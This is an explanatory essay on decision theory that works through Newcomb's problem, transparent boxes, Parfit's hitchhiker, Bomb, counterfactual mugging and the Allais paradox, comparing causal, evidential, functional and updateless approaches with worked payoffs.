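Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor like Omega but no coin toss. Nadia stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that Nadia would take only box B. Nobody can now change what the boxes hold. Should Nadia take both boxes or only box B?

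| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes leaves Nadia $1,000 better off. The causal argument from dominance is that an agent should choose the act that does better however things stand, provided neither act can affect how they stand. If p is Nadia's probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth 1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. A follower of CDT uses the same p in both sums, so she takes both boxes.

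If Nadia counts evidential dependence, p changes with the act, as her probability of Omega's prize did. With q again as the predictor's accuracy:

Value of taking only box B = 1,000,000 × q

Value of taking both = 1,000,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000

At 99% accuracy, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. Taking only box B is better whenever q is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* discusses a version in which a psychologist has made one mistake in two hundred predictions. At that rate, the sums are $995,000 and $6,000.

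Functional dependence gives the same sums as it did with Omega, because the predictor models Nadia's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and such a model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can expect the other to as well, although neither affects the other. Leslie (1991) called a similar link "quasi-causing". If a woman has an exact double in the other half of the universe, she can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie thought this was as good as causation for getting things done. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, but he still thought it rational to betray the other prisoner.

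Evidential and functional dependence differ when a correlation doesn't come from anyone modelling the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. If smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent and survival $1,000,000, the simplest form of EDT recommends not smoking, by the same calculation as before. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because the cancer does not depend on their choice causally or functionally. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon this example, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation it relies on would disappear.

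Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that meeting such a predictor is bad luck for a rational person. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, whatever their reasons, so a follower of CDT could get the million by being someone who predictably takes one box. They also deny that dominance is a neutral test. The claim that taking both boxes is better "however things stand" holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares's own test, the average amount of money each kind of agent ends up with, isn't neutral either, because it lets the prediction vary with the act.

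Nadia has not seen inside box B, so her evidence leaves open both worlds in which it is full and worlds in which it is empty. Her evidence rules out many other worlds, such as those with no predictor, but nothing in those worlds depends on what she does with the boxes. The actual-world view, the existence view and the preference view therefore agree. They all recommend taking both boxes if the dependence is causal, and taking only box B if it is evidential or functional.

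### When the box is visibly full

The views separate in a variant by Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that Nadia will leave box A behind on seeing that both are full. A policy now has to cover two observations, which gives four policies. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, they are worth:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average value |
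|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010 |

Nadia looks in box B and sees that it is full. If she updates on this, she rules out the worlds where it is empty. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. Followers of CDT still take both. Followers of EDT now do too, because taking the extra $1,000 is no longer evidence that box B is empty.

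As with Omega, each side can point to a group in which its own followers do better. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, but among all the people who meet the predictor, those with the best one-boxing policy average $979,010 more than those who always take both.

In this case, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before looking at the boxes. The blindfold would turn the case back into the standard problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000, so she should be willing to give up almost $979,000 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since information is supposed to help. They also argue that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could, and that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. Some causal decision theorists agree that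 agents would bind themselves, but deny that an agent who hasn't done so should act as if it had. They think it can be rational to want to bind oneself to an act that will be a mistake when the time comes.

Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. She treats her present thoughts as the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, and asks what would follow from each possible output. If it outputs "take one box", the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the box, so her brain probably runs the procedure and she gets the million. If it outputs "take both", the predictor has probably left the box empty, in which case she sees an empty box and her brain runs a different procedure. The first output leads to more money, so she takes one box. She therefore evaluates taking both, while looking at a full box, by imagining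 that she would probably have seen an empty one.

What would make it reasonable to think like this? *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* offers three possibilities. The post is about blackmail, where an agent that refuses to pay makes it unlikely that anyone will threaten it, but the possibilities carry over to the boxes:

- Other branches of reality exist, and Fiona's choice affects how many of them contain a full box.
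- There is only one reality, and taking both boxes would make the situation she is in impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- Fiona is, or might be, an abstract computation, and what it outputs settles what happens in the physical world.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to need no such commitment. On their account, the situations Fiona imagines are tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, and need not be possible worlds that exist outside her mind. But they admit that one of the two options she compares is impossible. If her procedure in fact outputs "take one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and there is no possible world where the same procedure gives a different output for the same input. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such cases.

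The second possibility also has a problem with fallible predictors. Out of every hundred people who would take both boxes, one sees a full box anyway. When she takes both, she gets $1,001,000. Her choice was evidence that the predictor would leave the box empty, but only a perfect predictor rules out every world in which someone sees a full box and takes both.

### The ride out of the desert

Many people who would take both transparent boxes think that the hitchhiker in Derek Parfit's problem should pay. Nadia is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad for Nadia as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, she must decide whether to pay.

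Suppose that the driver is also right about 99% of honest promises. The two policies are worth:

Paying = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Refusing = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

(If the driver never mistakes an honest promise for a lie, paying is worth exactly −1,000.)

Once the agent is in the city, the world in which the driver leaves them in the desert is excluded. A follower of FDT still pays, but followers of CDT and EDT refuse, because paying now costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. If they know in the desert that they will refuse, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

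Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is the same problem as the transparent boxes, and comparing the payoffs confirms it. If Nadia takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the box problem has three payoffs: $1,000,000 for leaving the $1,000, $1,001,000 for taking it, and $1,000 when box B is empty. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each gives −1,000, 0 and −1,000,000, which are the payoffs for paying in the city, refusing in the city and dying in the desert. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff cannot change which act is best, so anyone who pays the driver but takes both boxes needs a reason other than the payoffs for treating the two cases differently.

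There may be a relevant difference between the hitchhiker and box cases. Breaking a promise to the driver who saved Nadia's life is wrong in a way that taking an extra $1,000 from a box is not. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this moral element and the vividness of death in the desert affect people's judgements. If so, the common reaction to the hitchhiker case is weak evidence for updateless choice, because people may be responding to the promise.

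### Affecting another world or affecting which world is actual

*SUDT*, a LessWrong post on updateless choice, describes counterfactual mugging as a case in which an agent chooses for the sake of benefits in a world that the agent's observations have ruled out. This description fits the transparent boxes less well, because the million that Nadia gets by being a one-boxer is in the box in front of her.

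The two cases differ in which worlds' weights depend on Nadia's choice. With Omega, her policy shifts weight only among the heads worlds, and the tails worlds keep a total weight of 0.5 either way. With the transparent boxes, full-box worlds have a total weight of 0.99 if she would leave the $1,000 and 0.01 if she would take it. Her choice therefore shifts weight between worlds that fit what she sees and worlds that don't, so it bears on which world is actual.

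Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past"* gives an account of dependence that fits this difference. A decision procedure can run in several places, including a predictor's head, and it can affect whatever comes after each run but nothing before the first. The predictor runs Nadia's procedure before filling the box, so what Nadia will see depends on the procedure. In Omega's case, the prize depends on the procedure but the coin does not.

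*Two Types of Updatelessness* divides the cases by who gains. In "all-upside" cases, an agent that chooses from an earlier point of view gets more in its present situation. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. A commenter on the post replied that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the real difference is whether the agent's present situation could have come about if the agent had chosen otherwise.

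The two tests can classify the transparent boxes differently. With a perfect predictor, everyone who would leave the $1,000 gets $1 million and everyone who would take it gets $1,000, so leaving it has no downside. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, there are also worlds in which she mispredicts Nadia's choice. In those worlds, a policy of taking both boxes gets $1,001,000 and the best one-boxing policy gets $1,000. This makes the case mixed by the first test, though the odds are very good. By the commenter's test, it still differs from counterfactual mugging, because Nadia's choice still bears on whether she sees a full box.

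An agent who leaves the $1,000 need not care about unactualised worlds. Suppose Nadia cares only about the actual world, whichever one that is. She can still leave the $1,000 if she thinks that which world is actual depends on her choice, because she would prefer it to be one with a million in box B. *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes this idea furthest by treating a choice as a discovery about which possible world one lives in. The post concludes that it makes no difference whether the boxes are transparent. People who would take both boxes on seeing box B full will rarely see it full, while people who would take only box B will nearly always see it full.

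That describes the problem well before Nadia looks. But once she has seen the million, she has learned something about which world she is in. The post's list of worlds leads to one-boxing only if she keeps using the weights she had before she looked, and whether she should is the point in dispute. Caring only about the actual world is therefore a weaker commitment than the actual-world view, which also gives no weight to worlds that the evidence has ruled out. Someone who holds that view takes both boxes.

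Another proposal is that Nadia's choice makes some worlds "exist more". By leaving the $1,000, she gives the full-box worlds a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.01. Suppose she counts only those worlds, but lets their total weight vary with her choice instead of rescaling it to one. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking it is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010. She therefore takes one box, even though she ignores the empty-box worlds.

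If she does the same in the city, paying is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) = −990 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0 = 0, so she refuses. But the two problems have the same payoffs apart from a constant, so the method cannot be right as it stands. Leaving a world out of the sum is the same as giving it a value of zero. Zero is a bad result compared with the million in the boxes, but it is the best possible result in the hitchhiker case, so the method counts dying in the desert as being as good as a free ride.

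To fix this, Nadia has to say how bad it would be if the desert world were actual. If she values it at −1,000,000 and gives it full weight, she pays, but she is then giving weight to a world that her evidence has excluded. A commenter on *SUDT* made the related point that decisions that determine whether one is a conscious observer at all depend on the value one assigns to outcomes in which one does not exist, and that this value has no interpretation in terms of updating. Counterfactual mugging avoids the problem because the tails worlds have the same total weight whatever Nadia does, so she could care about the heads world half as much as her own and still get an answer that did not depend on where she set zero on her value scale.

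An agent that leaves the $1,000 need not want anything for the sake of people in worlds where the box is empty, but it must keep comparing its world with theirs after seeing that its own box is full. Counterfactual mugging requires more than this, because here Nadia can expect to have the million herself. She still has to choose an option she can see is worse for her, which loses her $1,000 here and would kill her in a variant called Bomb.

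The existence view is awkward to apply to these cases. If there is only one universe and it contains a full box, no empty-box world is real, so the view recommends taking both boxes. Lewis's universes do not help, because worlds with every combination of prediction and choice exist whatever Nadia does, as with Omega's prize. Some philosophers think modal realism puts everyone in a Newcomb problem with their own counterparts. The view is easiest to apply to quantum branches. If the predictor's mistakes depend on quantum events, most branches contain a full box when Nadia would take one box and an empty box when she would take both. The same goes for the driver's mistakes.

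In the table, "the other branches are real" refers to branches of this kind. The accuracy is 99% throughout. Evidential and functional decision theory share a column because they agree in all three cases.

| View | Dependence | Standard Newcomb | Transparent boxes, B full | Hitchhiker, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Causal | Take both | Take both | Refuse |
| Actual-world view | Evidential or functional | Take only B | Take both | Refuse |
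| Existence view, if the other branches are real | Evidential or functional | Take only B | Take only B | Pay |
| Existence view, if no other worlds are real | Evidential or functional | Take only B | Take both | Refuse |
| Preference view | Evidential or functional | Take only B | Take only B | Pay |

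## Why care only about the world one is in?

On the actual-world view, Nadia keeps her $100 when Omega asks for it, takes both transparent boxes and refuses to pay the driver. People who choose this way do worse on average, but their reasoning is simple. Agents look for evidence to find out which world their acts will affect. Once Nadia knows that the coin landed tails, giving up a sure $100 to benefit a world she knows is not hers looks like a mistake. Nesov himself granted in *Counterfactual Mugging* that paying seems absurd from the agent's position.

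In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) uses a choice of sandwiches to argue against choosing by old weights. Suppose Nadia used to think that she would prefer avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her old weights, yet she should obviously have the hummus. Abram Demski, who defends UDT, replied that an updateless agent would have the hummus too. If Nadia was 70% sure that she would prefer avocado, and only the sandwich she prefers is worth anything to her, a policy of always taking avocado gets her that sandwich 70% of the time, while a policy of taking whichever she turns out to prefer gets it every time. The example resembles Nadia's weather forecast, where updating and choosing by policy led to the same choice. To support the actual-world view, MacAskill needs a case where they lead to different choices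 and updating is clearly right.

### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent has no uncertainty to average over, so disputes about how to calculate expected utility should not matter.

He then describes a case called Bomb. Nadia must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, set up the boxes after running a simulation of Nadia. The predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that Nadia would take Right. She gets one prediction in a trillion trillion wrong, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Nadia is the last person in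 the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left, because if her decision procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

Let D be the number of dollars Nadia would give up to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left whatever she sees costs her D divided by a trillion trillion, on average. A policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs about $100. So Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But once she has seen the bomb, taking Left costs her D and taking Right costs her $100.

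MacAskill finds this recommendation much less plausible than the worst of CDT's or EDT's. He has other objections to FDT, including that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He concedes that a great deal of work might fix those problems, but he thinks any version of FDT will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

One reply compares judging FDT by the unlucky case to calling people fools for boarding a plane that crashed, but those passengers did not know the plane would crash, and Nadia can see the bomb. Demski's reply is better. He argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything that could have happened. In Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*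 (2025) likewise treats Bomb as a Newcomb problem. Someone who holds the actual-world view can agree with all of this. Demski has described a good way to compare agents before they meet the predictor, but Nadia has already met her and wants to know which box to take.

A commenter on the *Critique* pointed out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated Nadia sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left, and the real Nadia finds a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Taking Right on seeing a bomb then loses her almost nothing in expectation under the old weights, so UDT recommends it too. If the simulated Nadia sees a bomb, the real one cannot tell whether she is the simulation. She is then uncertain what her choice will do, so Guaranteed Payoffs no longer strictly applies. But if she cares only about herself, she should still take Right, because taking Left kills her if she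 is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated. The commenter concluded that this version of Bomb is a good objection to UDT for people with selfish values, since UDT in effect makes an agent altruistic towards its copies.

It is also unclear what "utility" means in the principle. If it means what Nadia gets in the actual world, Guaranteed Payoffs is the actual-world view restricted to cases of certainty, so someone who holds the preference view has no reason to accept it. If utility covers everything Nadia cares about, and she cares about the heads world, then paying Omega maximises her utility and the principle requires her to pay. Either way, the principle adds little to the argument. Bomb adds more, because anyone who thinks excluded worlds should keep their full weight has to be willing to burn to death to save $100.

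### Doing well on average

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection with a smaller stake. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it if you pay her $1 once. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely approaches anyone who won't, but she has approached you. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. On Schwarz's reading, FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He calls this insane, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

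Even judged by average results, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily accurate. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she misjudges people with a policy of paying and people with a policy of refusing at the same rate, e. Payers then lose 1 − e dollars on average, and refusers lose 1,000,000 × e. Refusing is better only if she is wrong less than about one time in a million. If she were right 99% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so a follower of FDT would pay the dollar too.

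If the blackmailer predicts accurately enough, people who refuse to pay do better as a group. Schwarz accepts this but denies that it makes refusing rational. Among people who are actually blackmailed, those who pay do far better. He proposes comparing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about, and thinks that selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this test. He admits that he cannot prove it is the right test.

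His point is easier to see in a card game. Suppose a dealer gives better hands to people she predicts will throw away an ace. Those people may win more than anyone else, but throwing away an ace is still a bad play. The hand does depend on how the person would play it, as a defender of FDT will reply, but a player who is already holding the ace cannot get a better hand by discarding it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. In Newcomb's problem, a parent who could see what was in the boxes when the daughter could not would hope that she took both. It also depends on what the world is like, since nobody would want a daughter to follow FDT in a place where people burn its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such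 cases as unfair, because the outcome depends on more than how the agent behaves in the dilemma. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the outcome depends on what is already in the box.

Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, where he finds no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child. But she already exists, and having the child would only make her life worse. Her choice counts as a success only if never having existed is treated as a bad result for her, which she avoids by having the child.

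It may still be a good idea to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail. MacAskill thinks we can apply expected utility separately to acts and to characters. The best kind of person to be might be someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperating is the wrong act. Someone who sees such a problem coming may therefore have good reason to bind herself in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) recasts the reasoning in Bomb as cooperation with one's past self. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with his blackmailer than give in, refusing is his best act in the actual world. He may rarely be blackmailed as a result, but he can refuse without caring about any other world.

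### Updating as indifference

Some defenders of updateless choice describe updating in a way that makes it look less innocent. Let m(w) be 1 if the world w contains Nadia in her present position, as a conscious observer who sees what she now sees, and 0 if it does not. If she updates, the value of a policy π is

Σ P(w; π) × m(w) × V(w) divided by Σ P(w; π) × m(w).

When Nadia updates, she divides by the total weight of the worlds in which she is in her present position. If her policy does not affect that total, dividing by it cannot change which policy is best, so she can skip the division. Her calculation is then the same as that of an agent that never updates but places no value on events in worlds where its present self does not exist. In counterfactual mugging, the tails worlds have a total weight of 0.5 whatever Nadia does. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50 and refusing is worth 0,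 so she refuses, as she would after updating in the usual way.

Described this way, updating seems to require strange preferences. The heads world contains a woman who was exactly like Nadia until the coin landed, and Nadia would not care at all what happened to her. On the actual-world view, Nadia need not be so callous, since she may care a great deal about any such woman who exists but believe that none does. Both descriptions lead to the same choices, so we cannot tell from her choices which is correct.

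The more serious problem arises when an agent's choice affects whether it is in its present position at all. Suppose Omega put Nadia into suspended animation in 2014 and wakes her in 2100. Humanity has either flourished or died out, and before waking she thought these equally likely. Omega hands her a button that will condemn her to a painful death if she presses it. It gives her the button only if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press, or humanity died out and it predicted that she would not. Otherwise it wakes her without a button. Say that Omega is right 99% of the time, that humanity's flourishing is worth 1,000 to her, and that pressing costs her 1. These are the weights of the worlds in which she has the button:

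| Policy | Humanity flourished | Humanity died out |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Don't press | 0.005 | 0.495 |

If Nadia updates on having the button and counts evidential dependence, she presses, because pressing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989 and not pressing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This is absurd, because nothing she does with the button can affect whether humanity died out decades ago. By the weights from before updating, pressing is worth 499.5 and not pressing is worth 500, so an updateless agent does not press. Nadia still presses if updating is treated as indifference, because the worlds with a button have a total weight of 0.5 under either policy, which gives the same ranking as updating did.

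This case is a problem for people who combine updating with evidential dependence. A follower of CDT also updates, but she holds humanity's fate fixed when comparing the two acts, so she does not press. Someone who counts functional dependence can do the same, because humanity's fate does not depend on her decision procedure. A follower of EDT can avoid pressing by not updating. A commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* thought, more generally, that EDT works well without updating.

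One proposal is that an agent could give some weight to worlds without its present self, but less than to worlds with it. With Omega's $10,000 prize, even slight concern for the heads world was enough to justify paying a reliable predictor. With the button, only nearly full concern changes the decision. If Nadia gives weight L to worlds where she has no button, pressing is worth 494.5 + 5 × L and not pressing is worth 5 + 495 × L, so she still presses unless L is above 0.999.

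A better variant of the proposal divides an agent's preferences into a part about itself, which changes with what it observes, and a part about others, which keeps its old weights. Nadia's concern for humanity then gives her no reason to press, since by the old weights humanity has an even chance under either policy. Her concern for herself gives her a reason not to press. In counterfactual mugging, her choice would depend on how she would spend the money. If she always spends half on herself and half on others, she counts only half of the heads prize, so with a perfect predictor she pays when the prize is more than $200. It makes some sense for her to stop caring about her own gains in the heads world, because the woman who would benefit there is not the one who is choosing. But this is no longer the actual-world view, because she still cares about the other people she would help in the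 heads world, and they don't exist if that world doesn't.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In counterfactual mugging, someone who refuses on tails at least keeps $100. Critics of the actual-world view have devised a version in which refusing does not seem to benefit the agent in any world. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells Nadia how it landed. Either way, Omega asks her for $100, and then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other result.

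| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma between Nadia and the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way. Whatever the other would do, each gets $100 more by refusing, but both do much better if both pay. The objection is that someone who considers only worlds that fit her evidence will refuse whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so get nothing either way.

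But Nadia does not have to care about the tails world in order to pay on heads. She gets the $10,000 in the heads world, where she is. Let c be the probability that she would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. If she updates on heads and counts evidential dependence, then:

Value of paying = −100 + 10,000 × c

Value of refusing = 10,000 × (1 − c)

Paying is better if c is above 0.505. Nadia is the same person with the same reasons whichever way the coin lands, and the result is hardly a reason to choose differently, so c is probably close to 1. She should therefore pay, even though she gives the tails world no weight. She also pays with functional dependence, if the same procedure would have settled her choice on tails.

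One reply is that the two choices are not strictly linked, because the agent makes a different observation in each case and could pay on heads but refuse on tails. Omega could weaken the link by asking for $200 on tails and still asking for $100 on heads. Even then, Nadia should pay on tails if c is above 0.51, and someone willing to give up $100 for $10,000 will usually give up $200 for it too. The change matters only if it makes her two choices almost independent. If they are independent, paying on heads gives her no evidence about whether she will get the prize, and it is no longer obvious that refusing is a mistake.

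If Nadia counts only causal dependence, she will refuse, since she cannot now affect what Omega predicted, and she will get nothing whichever way the coin landed. This is a reason to doubt CDT, but it does not refute the actual-world view. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between twins give the same kind of reason, and they do not require anyone to care about an excluded world either. Paying does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because Nadia knows how the coin landed but not what Omega predicted, so she is not certain what each act will bring. If Omega announced its prediction before asking for the money, the principle would apply, and she would have to refuse.

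The case does refute the cruder view that an agent can ignore excluded worlds altogether, because what Nadia would have done on tails affects how much money she gets on heads. The actual-world view lets her take this into account, since it excludes only the value of what would have happened on tails. However, the view works better with functional dependence than with causal or evidential dependence. Nadia gets nothing here if it is combined with causal dependence, and she presses the button if it is combined with evidential dependence. Functional dependence avoids both results.

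She still has no reason to pay in the original counterfactual mugging, where the prize is only in the heads world. Supporters of the new case have accepted that someone could consistently pay in one and refuse in the other. In the terms of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is an all-upside case if the agent makes the same choice on heads and tails, and counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The post says it is quite possible to construct decision theories that get the first kind of benefit without the second, and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example.

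## Can what might have happened change the value of what did happen?

On the actual-world view, gains and losses in excluded worlds do not count. Yet people often judge how good their actual situation is by comparing it with what might have been. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) gives the example of someone who chooses an exciting but risky job over a secure one and ends up unemployed. Knowing that they could have had the secure job may make being unemployed worse.

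Maurice Allais published the best-known case of this kind in 1953. In one version, Nadia will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. She chooses between lotteries L1 and L2, and separately between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
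| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 makes them millionaires for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But no utilities for the three prizes can produce both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L2 to L1 means that

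100 × u(1) > u(0) + 10 × u(5) + 89 × u(1), so 11 × u(1) > u(0) + 10 × u(5).

Preferring L3 to L4 means that

90 × u(0) + 10 × u(5) > 89 × u(0) + 11 × u(1), so u(0) + 10 × u(5) > 11 × u(1).

These contradict each other even if Nadia is cautious and values each extra million less than the last. If u(0) is 0, she should choose L1 and L3 when $5 million is worth more than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million, and L2 and L4 when it is worth less.

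Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are separable, so Nadia can ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever lottery she picks. Tickets 12–100 pay the same within each pair, and without them L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. The economist Paul Samuelson defended this assumption in 1952 by arguing that a coin that lands heads cannot also land tails, so what one would get on tails should not affect which prize one prefers on heads. The philosopher John Broome later asked how something that never happens could "possibly affect the value of something that does happen".

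One answer is that it can, through regret. If Nadia takes L1 and draws ticket 1, she has nothing and knows that she turned down a certain million. She has less reason for regret if L3 leaves her with nothing, because she would probably have got nothing from L4 either. L4 pays on only one of the 90 tickets on which L3 does not.

### Choosing by what lies ahead

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that people with preferences like these get into trouble when they choose in stages. Suppose Nadia learns whether her ticket is one of 12–100 before she chooses. If it is, she has no choice to make, and gets $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it is not, she has the same choice in both problems, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

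Hammond requires that a choice depend only on the part of the decision tree that is still ahead. He called his approach "consequentialism", though it is not the ethical doctrine of that name. Since the same choices lie ahead in both problems, Nadia must choose the same way in both. If she takes the certain million each time, she ends up following L4 in the second problem, although she would have picked L3 before learning anything. As *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out, she would pay to bind herself to L3 in advance. Whatever ticket she drew, she would then be worse off than if she had followed L3 without paying.

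Hammond also required an agent to choose in a decision tree as it would if it had to settle on a whole plan at the start. Given some technical assumptions, anyone who meets both requirements maximises expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, continues this approach for every kind of finite decision tree.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, recommend that someone with Allais's preferences reject the requirement about plans and keep the one about what lies ahead. L4 guarantees Nadia a prize only once she knows that her ticket is one of the first eleven. So if she wants to avoid risk or regret, it makes sense to plan from the start to take the certain million in the staged version, even though she would choose L3 in the version without stages.

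*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that Hammond's case fails whatever Nadia's ends are. If she values certain gambles for their own sake, the gambles open to her have changed, and nobody has shown that choosing differently is a mistake. If she values gambles only for their possible outcomes, paying to bind herself is a mistake, but she can avoid it by sticking to her plan, without giving up her preferences.

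### Why the mother does not toss again

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) presents a harder case for Hammond's requirement. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Her daughter wins the toss. The mother can now give her daughter the treat or toss again, just as she could before. If only what lies ahead matters, and she preferred tossing before, she should toss again, and then again after that. But she doesn't want to, because her son has had his chance. For Machina, a risk that someone has borne has been used up, but it is still relevant.

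Peter Diamond described the underlying problem in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson present it using two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to a hospital's only kidney. Most people would want the hospital to hold a fair lottery. But if utility depends only on who gets the kidney, the lottery is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it cannot be better than both.

In their paper on fairness, Bradley and Stefánsson also explain why the mother should not toss again. If she would toss again only when her daughter wins, her son has a three-quarters chance of getting the treat and her daughter only a quarter, so the second toss would make the first unfair. The explanation needs an addition to cover a mother who would toss again whoever won, since the chances would then stay equal. In that case the first toss would not decide anything and the same question would come up after the next one,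 so at some point she has to accept the result of a toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a version in which you can either give something to one person outright or toss a coin between two others and give the winner slightly less of it. Once the coin has landed, giving the whole thing to the first person would do a little more good. They argue that someone who cares about chances will still give it to the winner, because going back on the toss would take away the benefit of having given both people a chance. A later choice can undo an earlier chance in this way because a toss gives people a chance only if someone means to follow its result.

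In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that subjects most often chose equal chances beforehand, then switched to the option with fairer results once they knew how chance had turned out. The switch could be a lapse that the subjects would have liked to prevent, or it could be what they meant to do all along. To find out which, the researchers examined whether people wanted to commit themselves in advance and what they planned for each result. They found strong support for the view that people were consistent over time but did not judge their options only by what lay ahead. The experiment therefore supports Machina's objection to Hammond, although many subjects changed their choice after the chance event and the mother does not.

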